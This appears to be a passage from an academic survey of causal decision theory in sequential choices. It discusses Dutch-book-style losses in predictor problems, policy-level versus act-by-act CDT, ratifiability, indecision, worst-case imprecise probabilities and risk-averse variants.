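Spencer's argument against CDT relies on a related principle, the Guaranteed Principle. In Spencer's terms, a decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows that some particular option in it would yield that amount, and forces an amount if she knows that every option in it would. According to this principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $n to one that forces less than $n.

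A decision that forces $40 is better than one that forces $35. Adding options to the first can't make it worse for a rational agent, because she doesn't have to take them. So she should also prefer any decision that guarantees her $40 if she wants it to the one that forces $35. This principle applies only to agents who expect to choose well. Someone with a brain lesion that made him pick the worst available option would be right to avoid extra options.

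In Two Rooms, Room 1 forces $35, and Room 2 guarantees $40 because of the envelope. The Guaranteed Principle therefore requires a rational agent to prefer Room 2, but an agent who follows act-by-act CDT prefers Room 1. Spencer's calculation doesn't need a near-perfect Frustrater. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to box A holding the $100, 40% to box B holding it, and 20% to an even split. Suppose also that if one box holds everything, she expects to pick that box only 20% of the time. Entering Room 2 is then worth

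0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26,

which is less than $35. But if she values "enter Room 2 and take A" as a single option, using the same probabilities, she gets

0.4 × $100 + 0.4 × $0 + 0.2 × $50 = $50.

Taking B is also worth $50. The two figures differ for the same reason as the buyer's figures for Monday and Tuesday.

Spencer grants that CDT would satisfy the principle if sequences of acts were options. The agent would then have four options: Room 1, or Room 2 followed by A, B or the envelope. He proposes that she prefers one decision to another if some sequence that includes the first is better than every sequence that includes the second. At least one of the boxes is always worth $50 or more to her, so she would prefer Room 2. He still thinks CDT violates the principle, because he denies that sequences are options.

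Policy-CDT would also satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in a strange way. Spencer expects a rational agent to prefer Room 2 because she would take the envelope there and leave with $40. Under policy-CDT she enters Room 2 to take a box, and if the Frustrater is nearly perfect, the box is almost certainly empty. She then leaves with nothing, while an agent who violates the principle leaves with $35. Spencer's original complaint, that CDT wrongly tells the agent to pass up the envelope in the Frustrater case, also applies to policy-CDT.

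In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) develops the idea in reply to Spencer. He traces the violation of the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms to a difference in how causal decision theorists value present and future acts, and he proposes a version of CDT that values them alike. This version respects the principle in Two Rooms, but Rothfus shows that it violates the principle in other cases, so removing the difference is not enough to secure the principle in general. Those violations can't come from a simple choice among policies that meets all the conditions of the dominance proof, because in such a choice the policy that leads to the guaranteed $n dominates every policy that leads to a smaller forced amount.

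Rothfus's later paper, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), makes dynamic inconsistency look less like a special fault of CDT. Critics who accuse CDT or EDT of dynamic inconsistency assume certain things about what the agent knows and believes. Rothfus finds that, under those assumptions, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem.

### Later acts as interventions

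In the opt-out case, an agent who applies CDT act by act pays on Monday, but one who uses CDT to choose a whole policy doesn't. Yet Everitt, Leike and Hutter, in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), prove that choosing by policy and choosing by act are equivalent for a causal decision theorist, which seems to make the dispute pointless.

In their model, an agent alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as the contents of a box, can influence both what she does and what she observes. They represent a causal supposition with the do-operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Applying do(a) sets the agent's act to a from outside. This cuts the link from the hidden state to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the state.

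When they extended EDT to sequences of decisions, they found that it splits into two versions, because an agent can treat either her next act or her whole policy as evidence. In one of their examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and she may later meet a kitten. If she treats her whole policy as evidence, she takes her intention not to pet any kitten as a sign that she is healthy, so she skips the doctor. An agent who treats only her next act as evidence doesn't have that reassurance yet, so she goes to the doctor.

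CDT doesn't split in this way. Write h for the history so far, s for the hidden state, a for the next act and e for the next observation. If the agent intervenes only on her next act, the probability of e is

Σ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a), summing over hidden states s.

If she intervenes on every act her policy prescribes from now on, the expression gains extra factors for the later observations. Because the next observation comes before all of those, she sums over their possible values, and the extra factors sum to 1. Interventions also provide no evidence about s, so P(s | h) does not change. The two probabilities are therefore equal after every history.

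The result doesn't conflict with the opt-out case because neither theory that Everitt and colleagues compare is the kind of act-by-act CDT that produces the Dutch book. They define the value of an act as the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of the situation that follows. They calculate the second part by intervening again to set the next act to whatever the policy prescribes. Their model includes probabilities for the agent's acts given the hidden state, but the agent never uses them to forecast what she will do later. The buyer who pays on Monday does make such a forecast when he predicts that his purchase will probably match the seller's prediction.

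In the opt-out case, their definition gives the same advice as policy-CDT. Suppose the hidden state is the seller's prediction, and B1 and B2 are equally likely. Buying a box on Tuesday is then worth $0.50. Declining on Monday is worth as much as the situation it leads to, which is also $0.50, so the buyer declines on Monday and buys a box on Tuesday.

Their theory differs from policy-CDT, though, because it treats past acts as evidence. In Spencer's betting case, an agent who has taken both boxes updates on having done so and then bets that the predictor was right. Everitt and colleagues require each act in a policy to be best at the time the agent performs it, which rules out "both boxes, bet he was wrong", the policy that policy-CDT picked at even odds. This difference doesn't affect the opt-out case because the seller never predicted what the buyer would do on Monday, so declining gives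 the buyer no evidence about the boxes.

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, make a related point about causal models, in which equations describe how some variables depend on others. Their results cover only one-step decisions, but they discuss what to expect from sequences. Suppose an agent prefers setting Y to y and Z to z over setting Y to y and Z to z′. Once she has set Y to y, she will still prefer setting Z to z, because setting the two variables together is equivalent to setting them one after the other. Her preferences over such sequences are therefore dynamically consistent. Similarly, if the buyer treated both of his acts as interventions and on Monday preferred "decline and buy B1" to "decline and buy nothing", he would still have that preference on Tuesday.

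Halpern and Piermont add that this need not hold for more complicated interventions, and that some of the consistency disappears in models of the kind David Lewis used. In Lewis's models, the agent evaluates an act by looking at the closest possible world in which she performs it, and which worlds are closest depends on where she starts. If she moves to the closest world with one act, and from there to the closest world with a second, she may reach a quite different world from the closest one in which she performs both. So a causal decision theorist who relies on Lewis's account can't assume that treating every act as an intervention will make her consistent.

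## The case for deciding each choice on its own

On Monday, a buyer who follows policy-CDT treats Tuesday's purchase as part of his current decision. Many decision theorists object that on Monday he can only decide whether to pay the $0.20, and that what he buys on Tuesday will be up to him on Tuesday. If rationality governs only the options someone has now, his four policies aren't options, and it doesn't matter that one dominates another.

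### Whether a sequence of acts can be an option

Spencer relies on this objection when he denies that "enter Room 2 and take box A" is an option in Two Rooms, where the agent can at first choose only a room. He cites Brian Hedden, James Joyce and John Pollock for this view and McClennen against it, but doesn't argue for it himself.

The usual argument, from control, starts from the premise that it is pointless to tell someone she ought to do something she can't do. As Koon explains in *Options must be external* (2020), Hedden requires of any account of options that an agent be able to carry out each of her options, and that which options she has depend only on her state of mind. Koon argues that these constraints can't both hold, because someone might always be standing by, unnoticed, ready to stop the agent from acting, and her state of mind would be the same either way. Koon therefore gives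 up the second constraint but calls the first indispensable, and the argument from control depends only on the first.

The philosopher Frank Jackson's case of Professor Procrastinate shows what the ability constraint excludes. An editor asks the professor to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review on time, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. He would fully intend to write it, but his record shows that he always finds an excuse. Chappell, in *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), argues he should decline. He can choose to accept at one time and to write at another, but he can't choose both at any one time. "Possibilists" think he should accept, because he could go on to write the review. In Chappell's view, they confuse what an agent controls at some time or other with what he controls when he decides.

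Chappell doesn't limit options to momentary acts. Driving to the store takes many steps, but someone can decide now to do it, and the decision will be effective. In the comments, the philosopher Doug Portmore suggested that an agent now controls a later act if intending to do it would result in her doing it and intending not to do it would result in her not doing it. Chappell thought this definition would do for many purposes.

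By this definition, a buyer who follows act-by-act CDT has no control on Monday over what he buys on Tuesday. Whatever he resolves to do about the boxes, resolving to do it makes some other choice look better to him, so he has a reason to abandon his resolution.

But if a buyer's resolutions on Monday reliably determined what he did on Tuesday, he would have control over Tuesday's choice, and whole policies would be options for him. The argument from control therefore proves only that a policy isn't an option for someone who will reconsider each choice when it comes, as act-by-act CDT requires.

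In *What Are Our Options?*, Portmore counts sets of actions among an agent's options, provided that she can secure them at the time. He has also argued that a moral theory has to judge sequences as well as single acts, using a case that Chappell discusses in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009). A patient needs one of two drugs, but taking both would kill him. The doctor may give either drug, so giving both seems to be wrong although each act is permissible. Chappell doesn't think the case supports Portmore's conclusion. Someone who favors deciding each choice on its own can explain the case without judging the sequence, since once the doctor has given one drug, giving the other is wrong because it would kill the patient.

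### Sequences an agent knows to be worse

Ahmed's objection to act-by-act CDT threatens the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. According to Ahmed, whatever supports this principle also supports the principle that you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know in advance that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative series. CDT violates this second principle, so Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists have no good reason to hold the first.

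In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the principle for single acts has its own motivation, which is that you should make the most of your present situation. You aren't doing that if you know that another act available to you now would turn out better. The same idea doesn't support the principle for sequences, because you directly control only your present choice and should treat your future acts like those of another person.

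He compares the buyer with two people in a prisoner's dilemma who both defect. Each would have done better if both had cooperated, and better still if only the other had. But neither could have brought about either outcome, so this doesn't count against their choices. In the same way, the buyer would have been $0.20 better off if he had declined on Monday and bought nothing on Tuesday. But on Monday he could choose only whether to decline that day, and if he had declined, he would have bought a box on Tuesday.

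Schwarz takes the same view of regret. A buyer who has paid the $0.20 may think, "I should have declined and then walked away." But he knows that if he had declined, he wouldn't have walked away, so he has no reason to regret paying.

Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why accepting a sure loss can still seem like an obvious mistake, without assuming that sequences of choices can be irrational. For example, someone might pay a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. According to Doody, we all want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and we find a sequence of choices irrational when the person had a chance to hide something unflattering and didn't take it. If this is right, the intuition is poor evidence that accepting a sure loss is a mistake. But Doody's explanation doesn't answer Oesterheld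 and Conitzer's objection that the buyer loses money he could have kept.

Schwarz admits that a puzzle remains. It isn't surprising that the prisoners' choices combine badly, since they want different things. But one might expect a single agent's choices to combine well if her desires stay the same, she changes her beliefs only in response to what she learns, and she knows that she will choose rationally throughout. Schwarz therefore investigates how much consistency CDT can guarantee under these conditions.

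### Choosable and implementable policies

Schwarz calls a policy rationally choosable if it would be rational to choose in a hypothetical problem whose options are whole policies. A policy is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. For Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer, the policy of declining and then buying whichever box ranks first is choosable but not implementable, because on Monday act-by-act CDT requires him to pay. Paying is implementable, but another policy dominates it, so it is not choosable.

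The most natural consistency requirement is that every choosable policy should be implementable (the implementation principle). If a policy is the best way for an agent to reach her goals, rationality ought to allow her to carry it out.

Schwarz also considers a cruder requirement, that if a policy has the highest expected utility, each act in it should have the highest expected utility when the agent has to choose whether to do it. He thinks causal decision theorists should reject it, because a policy may rank first only while the agent believes she won't choose it. In Spencer's betting case, "both boxes, bet he was wrong" stops ranking first once the agent has taken both boxes.

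Most of the literature uses a third requirement, referred to here as the continuation principle. If a policy is choosable, the rest of it should stay choosable as the agent carries it out. This is essentially Huttegger and Rothfus's condition.

### When the rest of a policy stays best

Schwarz assumes that an agent can rationally choose only ratifiable options, and he proves a lemma about ratifiable policies. Suppose that policy P consists of doing a now and b later. Write U(x; P) for the causal expected utility of x, calculated with the credences the agent would have if she were certain that she would carry out P. The lemma states that if

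U(a then b; P) ≥ U(any other policy; P),

then, once she has done a,

U(b; P) ≥ U(any other later act; P).

If a policy is best on the assumption that an agent chooses it, the rest of the policy is still best on that assumption after she has begun to follow it.

The proof compares P with policies that differ from it only in the later act. Let c be any other later act. Since P is at least as good as every other policy,

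U(a then b; P) ≥ U(a then c; P).

The agent has now done a and is considering c. Schwarz assumes that supposing a different later act doesn't change the earlier ones, so when she asks what would happen if she did c, she still takes it as certain that she did a. He also assumes that if supposing c leaves a certain, then supposing c is equivalent to supposing a and c together. It follows that U(c; P) equals U(a then c; P). By the same reasoning, U(b; P) equals U(a then b; P). Replacing both sides of the inequality gives

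U(b; P) ≥ U(c; P).

Doing *a* doesn't change the calculation, because she has learned only that she did *a*, and the credences in U(x; P) are already based on the assumption that she does. The proof works the same way for longer policies.

Whether CDT satisfies the continuation principle depends on what else it requires of a choice. Under what Schwarz calls permissive CDT, an agent may choose any ratifiable option, so the lemma guarantees that the rest of a choosable policy stays choosable. Schwarz prefers best-equilibrium CDT, which requires the agent to choose, from among the ratifiable options, the one with the highest expected utility given that she chooses it. He shows with his Two Buttons example that this version violates the principle.

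An agent may press a first button or not, and then a second button or not. A predictor has forecast both choices, and she is certain that he was right. He wired the buttons according to his forecast:

| | He predicted "first button only" | He predicted anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press the first only | $12 | $0 |
| Press the second only | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

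Pressing both is the only ratifiable policy. If she is certain that she will press both, she is in the right-hand column, where pressing both pays most. If she is certain that she will press only the first, she is in the left-hand column, where pressing neither would pay $3 more. If she is certain that she will follow either of the other two policies, she is in the right-hand column, where she would rather press both.

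Suppose she starts on the only choosable policy by pressing the first button. She can no longer get the $15, so two ratifiable options remain. Pressing the second button is worth $10 given that she presses it. Leaving it alone is worth $12 given that she leaves it alone, and nothing she can still do would pay more. Permissive CDT allows either option. Best-equilibrium CDT requires her to leave the second button alone, which rules out finishing a policy that was choosable a moment earlier.

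This inconsistency doesn't cost her anything. She gets $12 instead of $10 by abandoning the policy, because the predictor foresaw that she would abandon it. Schwarz doesn't understand why so many authors concentrate on the continuation principle, which concerns what an agent should think of a policy while she is carrying it out, even if carrying it out would be irrational. He thinks the principle is appealing only if choosable policies are implementable to begin with.

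Best-equilibrium CDT violates the implementation principle too. Schwarz takes Ahmed's betting sequence and lets the agent toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The only choosable policy is then to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. But if she makes the choices one at a time, best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box and bet that the predictor was right. Permissive CDT at least allows her to carry out the choosable policy.

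### From policies to single acts

The lemma isn't enough to prove that permissive CDT always satisfies the implementation principle. It compares ways of completing a policy, but an agent who decides each choice on its own ranks only the acts available now and predicts what she will do later. Schwarz therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that the agent is always certain what she would do later if she made a given choice now. The second is that if she is certain that she will do a now and b later, she is also certain that she would do b on the supposition that she does a. He thinks the first assumption is often true but implausible as a general rule.

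If an agent doesn't know what she would do later, an act may be worth more to her than any policy that begins with it. Schwarz calls such cases "bizarre" and leaves them for further work, but they aren't hard to construct. In one, the seller is generous. On Tuesday she will let the buyer choose one of two closed boxes to keep, and she has put $3 in the box she expected him to take. He thinks she is right three times in four, and he has no idea which box he will pick. On Monday, she offers him $2 to skip the giveaway.

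If the buyer thinks each box is equally likely to hold the money, "decline, then take B1" and "decline, then take B2" are each worth ½ × $3 = $1.50. Accepting the $2 is therefore the best policy, and it stays best if he is certain he will choose it. But declining, considered by itself, is worth 0.75 × $3 = $2.25, because whichever box he takes is probably the one she expected. So accepting is choosable but not implementable, even under permissive CDT. In this reversal of the opt-out case, he makes more on average if he decides each choice on its own.

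Gallow's three-box case, in which the agent always pays $60 to swap, also causes trouble for consistency. In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow argued that some policy must be permissible at the start, and that it must be one that keeps the first box, because such policies dominate swapping. But after the first choice, CDT forbids keeping that box. Schwarz answered that the agent can't rationally choose any policy here. She has to remain undecided until something other than a rational choice settles which box she takes. She then learns something she couldn't have foreseen, and his principles don't cover sequences in which that happens. He agreed that it was odd for this information to make such a difference. When Gallow extended the continuation principle to policies that an agent may perform but can't choose, Schwarz conceded that the extended principle appeared to fail.

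His results also don't settle the original opt-out case, because no policy in it is ratifiable. Both consistency principles apply only to choosable policies, so the case can't violate them. But the buyer still has to do something on Monday, and in *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz says that what the buyer should do depends on whether the seller can foresee how his indecision will end. If she can't, an undecided buyer makes money on average and shouldn't pay. If she can, the buyer has no stable state to settle into, and Schwarz is less sure what rationality requires.

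### Why Monday's buyer and Tuesday's buyer disagree

We therefore can't use theorems about ratifiable policies to answer Oesterheld and Conitzer's challenge that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the buyer's change of view. We normally expect two people with the same goals and information to agree on what to do.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow advises causal decision theorists to accept such losses as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". In the ordinary tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture each add animals because it benefits them, and together they ruin the pasture. Gallow thinks that if an agent can't bind her future selves, her earlier and later selves are like separate people who each face their own decision and can't coordinate, so a series of rational choices may predictably ruin her. He adds that evidential decision theorists end up poorer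 than causal ones in some other sequences. But he accepts that causal decision theorists who adopt this defence have to be much more careful about how they formulate diachronic Dutch book arguments, and that they can't use Ian Wells's recent argument against evidential decision theory, which relies on such losses.

Schwarz agrees that we can't always judge whether each choice was rational by what an agent earns over a sequence, but he rejects the comparison with the tragedy of the commons. The herders ruin the pasture because each cares about his own animals. He argues that no tragedy could arise if they all cared only about the total, and at both stages of Gallow's example the agent cares only about her total payoff.

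This claim is too strong in general, because people with the same goal can still work against each other if their beliefs differ. In Spencer's betting case, such a difference puts the earlier and later selves in a prisoner's dilemma. But the buyer in the opt-out case has the same beliefs about the boxes on both days, so neither a conflict of goals nor a conflict of beliefs explains why he pays.

Schwarz suggests that the swapping case is closer to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gives causal decision theorists worse options. The predictor puts the $100 bill in box A if he expects an agent to take A and swap it, but leaves A empty if he expects her to take A and keep it. Gallow had already rejected this sort of reply, since someone who never paid to swap would make more on average with the same boxes. The reply certainly fails in the opt-out case, where paying costs $0.20 more than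 turning down both offers, whatever the boxes contain.

The remaining defense of act-by-act CDT is that the buyer has control over different things on the two days, even though he ranks the policies in the same order on both. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT, and she pays the $0.20. She can't choose his purchase for him, so she has to predict it, and given her prediction, paying is sensible. If Monday's buyer is in the same position as the wife, he can have a reason to pay even if his goals and information are the same as those of Tuesday's buyer.

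The argument from control explains Monday's payment but doesn't justify Tuesday's purchase. The buyer counts the purchase as a loss on Monday and as a gain on Tuesday. By Tuesday he controls the purchase, but that doesn't make the box any more likely to contain money. A causal decision theorist has to add that an agent evaluating an act he controls should ignore what the act indicates about the boxes. That is the central claim of CDT, and Ahmed denies it, so someone could accept the whole argument from control and still side with him. Gallow likewise points out that causal and evidential decision theorists can each accept or deny that an agent should stick to her original plan.

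Spencer accepts the argument from control and thinks that a perfectly rational agent can be open to exploitation over time, but he still rejects CDT because it violates the Guaranteed Principle. In his view, a rational agent never has to protect herself from her own way of choosing, but an agent who follows CDT protects herself in this way when she chooses Room 1.

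## The case for changing how single choices are made

Under policy-CDT, the buyer no longer pays on Monday, but he still buys a box on Tuesday and, by the seller's figures, loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also attribute the sure loss to the prospect of that purchase. A theory on which the buyer should not buy a box would therefore solve both problems, because he would lose nothing on Tuesday and so would have no reason to pay on Monday to avoid a loss.

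Most proposals for changing CDT in this way are meant to keep its advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the causal dominance principle behind that advice, which forbids choosing a dominated option.

### Ratifiable options and the coin

One proposal allows an agent to choose only ratifiable options. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable because the agent expects it to earn $1,000 more than taking one box, whatever he believes about the prediction. In the sale, no option is ratifiable. If the buyer is certain he will take one box, he would rather have the other. If he is certain he will walk away, he expects to gain at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 by buying either box.

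A coin that the seller can't predict gives him another option. Suppose he buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. If she predicted that he would buy one of the boxes, only the other box holds $3, and the coin picks it half the time:

½ × $2 + ½ × (−$1) = $0.50

If she predicted no purchase, both boxes are full and he gains $2. So he makes at least $0.50 on average, and the seller has to agree, because the coin flip is independent of her prediction.

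Tossing the coin is also ratifiable, as long as a buyer who is sure to toss it thinks the predictor was equally likely to predict either box. Both boxes and the toss are then worth the same to him, and walking away is worth less. Tossing a coin weighted toward B1 would not be ratifiable, because the predictor would be more likely to have predicted B1, and he would do better to buy B2 outright. A buyer who can toss a fair coin therefore has no reason to pay on Monday.

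Ordinary CDT allows the buyer to toss the coin but never requires it, because the value of the toss is the average of the two boxes' values and can't exceed the value of the better one. If the boxes are tied, he may break the tie alphabetically, and the seller can learn to expect that. She could also break the tie herself by always adding a cent to B1. A buyer who has to choose a ratifiable option would then lean slightly toward B1, until he thought she was a third of a percentage point more likely to have predicted B1 than B2. That difference exactly offsets the extra cent.

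But the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that his decision to toss it should be as predictable as any other. If she predicts that decision correctly 75% of the time, a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin thinks that each box has at most a 25% chance of holding money. He would then rather walk away, but that isn't ratifiable either, so he again has no ratifiable option.

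This countermove doesn't guarantee her a profit from an ordinary causal decision theorist, who may decline to buy because he suspects she expected him to randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also describe a seller who watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. The toss then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT itself values it at about −$1, and the buyer is left with his original three options.

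A defender of CDT could reply that the buyer should be able to randomise without the seller noticing. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one could equally claim that Newcomb-like problems are impossible. They also want a decision theory to work for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that the version of CDT they study, which requires ratifiability, works badly when agents can't randomise.

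*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which is about agents that learn which options give good results, also calls a requirement to randomise unsatisfactory. It uses a simplified version of the sale to show that its agents can't achieve Hannan-consistency, which roughly means doing as well in the long run as the best single option would have done. This is hard in the original sale because, if the seller foresees every purchase, someone who buys a box each time always gets an empty one, even though one of the two boxes will have been full at least half the time.

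### Remaining undecided

Other versions of CDT use what an agent learns from her own inclinations. In the procedure Solomon (2025) describes in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, the agent calculates the expected utility of each option and becomes a little more confident that she will choose the best one. She then updates her beliefs about the world to match, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. At this equilibrium, all the options she might still choose are equally good.

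In Newcomb's problem, the procedure leads to taking both boxes. In the sale, a buyer who leans toward B1 comes to think that B1 is empty and shifts toward B2, then back, until he is evenly balanced between them. He rules out buying nothing because at least one box always looks better.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what the buyer should do next. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) reports that James Joyce thinks an agent at equilibrium may choose any of the balanced options, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. Neither answer protects the buyer from losing money. If he takes B1 and the seller could foresee this with 75% accuracy, he loses $0.25 on average, although he valued the box at $0.50 or more. If on Monday he expects this to happen, he will pay to avoid it.

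In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz suggests that indecision may be a distinct state of mind. On this view, an agent can control whether she is undecided, but if she is, a chance process outside her conscious reasoning selects the act. Ahmed had objected that an agent who is indifferent between two acts, yet 90% confident of doing one, has given up her agency. Schwarz replies that someone can choose one of two equally good options and be confident of taking it. He adds that in unstable problems we should perhaps accept that the agent has less agency than usual.

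Under Schwarz's version of CDT, the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, being undecided works just like the coin. The buyer then expects to make at least $0.50 on average, so he turns down Monday's offer and does better than an evidential decision theorist, who leaves with nothing.

Indecision is less attractive if the seller can foresee how it will end. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz explains why using Death in Damascus, where Death waits in whichever city he predicted a man would choose. Suppose dying is worth −10 and surviving 0. A man who is evenly undecided thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to either one is worth −5. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, indecision is worth the average of the two, also −5, so it is stable. But if Death can foresee where an undecided man will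 end up, indecision is worth −10. Deciding on either city then looks better than indecision, but once the man decides on one, the other looks better.

In the sale, too, no decision is stable, and neither is remaining undecided. If the seller can foresee with 75% accuracy which box an undecided buyer will end up with, remaining undecided is worth −$0.25 to the buyer, while deciding on one of the boxes looks worth at least $0.50.

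Schwarz isn't sure how to treat such problems. Perhaps every option is irrational, or standards of rationality don't apply, or we need a backup rule. In the sale, Schwarz finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, and a rule that gave this result would remove the problem.

One backup rule that Schwarz considers evaluates sets of options as if each set were a single option. A set passes if it still seems best on the assumption that the agent will choose something from it, and she picks the best set that passes. If she can't be stably undecided among its members, she may choose any of them. This rule wouldn't keep the buyer from buying. Buying nothing fails the test on its own, so any set that passes must include buying a box.

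Gallow, commenting on the post, objected that a theory of this kind contradicts itself if it treats indecision as an option. Suppose the man can go to either city or remain undecided, and remaining undecided means certain death. Under the theory, he should end up 50% confident of going to each city and certain that he won't remain undecided. But being 50% confident of each is being undecided. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but maintained that a theory that recommends it must allow for a predictor who may punish it.

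The seller may find it hard to predict what an undecided agent will finally choose. Neal imagines an agent with a button that switches between two choices and a hidden timer that makes the current choice final. If she follows CDT and keeps updating on her own leanings, she will press the button again and again. Her final choice will depend on exactly when she presses it, which in turn depends on stray thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that predicting her choice with even 80% accuracy would require simulating her thoughts in detail.

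Neal's argument is about Newcomb insurance (Ahmed's sequence of a Newcomb problem and a bet), but the buyer in the sale wavers in the same way. The wavering helps him only if it continues to the end. If he notices that the boxes are balanced and takes B1 out of habit, as Joyce would allow, the seller can learn the habit. If he is a computer program whose code she has, she can run a copy and see what he ends up choosing.

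### Several probabilities and the worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change. The buyer may have no good reason to settle on a single set of probabilities for what the boxes contain. He could instead keep several sets and judge each option by whichever set gives it the lowest expected value.

Suppose he considers both what he would believe if he were sure to buy B1 and what he would believe if he were sure to buy B2. The seller is right 75% of the time, and we can split her errors evenly between the other two predictions.

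| | She probably predicted B1 | She probably predicted B2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | −$0.25 |
| Buy B2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On Tuesday he buys nothing, because that option has the best worst case. He expects this on Monday, so he values turning down the first offer at $0 and paying at −$0.20. He therefore turns down both offers and keeps all his money.

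Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has probabilities for the million that range from 1% to 99%. In the worst case, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so an agent who follows the worst-case rule takes both. The rule never recommends a dominated option, because the option that dominates it does better under every set of probabilities, including the worst.

This gives a causal decision theorist every result he could want in all three problems, but only if he considers the right probabilities. Buying a box looks bad in the worst case only if he considers a probability below one-third that it is full. A buyer who considers only probabilities between 40% and 60% would still buy, so the theory also needs a rule for which probabilities he should consider.

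Some philosophers would also object to his declining both boxes. The boxes are roughly complementary bets, since whenever one is empty the other is full, and philosophers have commonly argued that a rational agent should always accept one of two such bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley's argument that agents with imprecise probabilities may decline both, and that this protects them from Dutch books, though Bradley had a very different kind of Dutch book in mind.

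The worst-case rule can also make the buyer too cautious. Suppose a friendly seller charges the same $1 but puts $3 in whichever box she expects him to buy. If she is right 75% of the time, he makes $1.25 on average from buying either box. But with the two sets of probabilities above, she may have expected him to buy the other box, so each is worth about −$0.63 in the worst case and he buys neither.

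### Risk aversion

Solomon shows that a causal decision theorist can take the safe option in some of these cases if he is averse to risk. Here, being averse to risk means that he values an extra dollar less as he gets richer and also gives the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability calls for, even when outcomes are measured in utility.

Solomon uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the improvement over the previous one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Solomon's example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p².

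In the Frustrater case, where the agent can take a $40 envelope or one of two boxes, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance that he predicted each box. Each box is then worth

0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25,

so she takes the envelope. If she expects to do this, she also has a reason to enter Room 2 in Spencer's Two Rooms, since she will leave with $40 instead of $35.

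Risk aversion also helps in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, which would be worth 100 to him if he isn't one and −1,000 if he is. He thinks that probably only a psychopath would press it. If he is 95% confident that he isn't a psychopath, pressing is worth 45 under ordinary CDT and −7.25 under the cautious version. But risk aversion makes no difference in Death in Damascus, where both cities are equally risky. It doesn't help even if the man can also toss a coin that Death can't predict, because the coin is just as risky.

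Solomon doesn't discuss the sale, but the formula is easy to apply. A box leaves the buyer either $1 down or $2 up, so its value to him is

−1 + 3 × P(money in the box)².

If the buyer gives each box an even chance of being full, both are worth −$0.25 and he declines. But once he is certain he will decline, he thinks each box has at least a 75% chance of being full, which makes it worth at least $0.69, so he wants to buy. If we again split the seller's errors evenly, he reaches equilibrium when he is only about 5% confident of declining. In the Frustrater case, Solomon's cautious agent is about 85% confident of taking the envelope at equilibrium. Declining is harder to stick to because a seller who predicts it puts $3 in both boxes, whereas the Frustrater puts only $50 in each box on predicting that the agent will take the envelope.

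Caution makes the seller's job harder. To be sure of selling a box to this buyer, she has to offer a prize above $4, which is profitable only if she predicts correctly more than 75% of the time. With a risk-neutral buyer, she needs only to be right more than 50% of the time. But if a cautious buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday, he is even keener on Monday to avoid the purchase, and would pay up to $0.81 to do so. In Newcomb's problem, he still takes both boxes, because an extra $1,000 in every outcome raises an option's value by $1,000 whatever his attitude to risk.

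### Stable advice that still loses money

One possible explanation for the buyer's loss is that CDT's advice changes as he makes up his mind. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow proposes a theory whose advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. To compare two options, the agent supposes in turn that she has chosen each one and considers how much better or worse it is than the other. She prefers the one that compares more favorably. With more than two options, she compares them in pairs and, if her preferences form a cycle, gives priority to the strongest.

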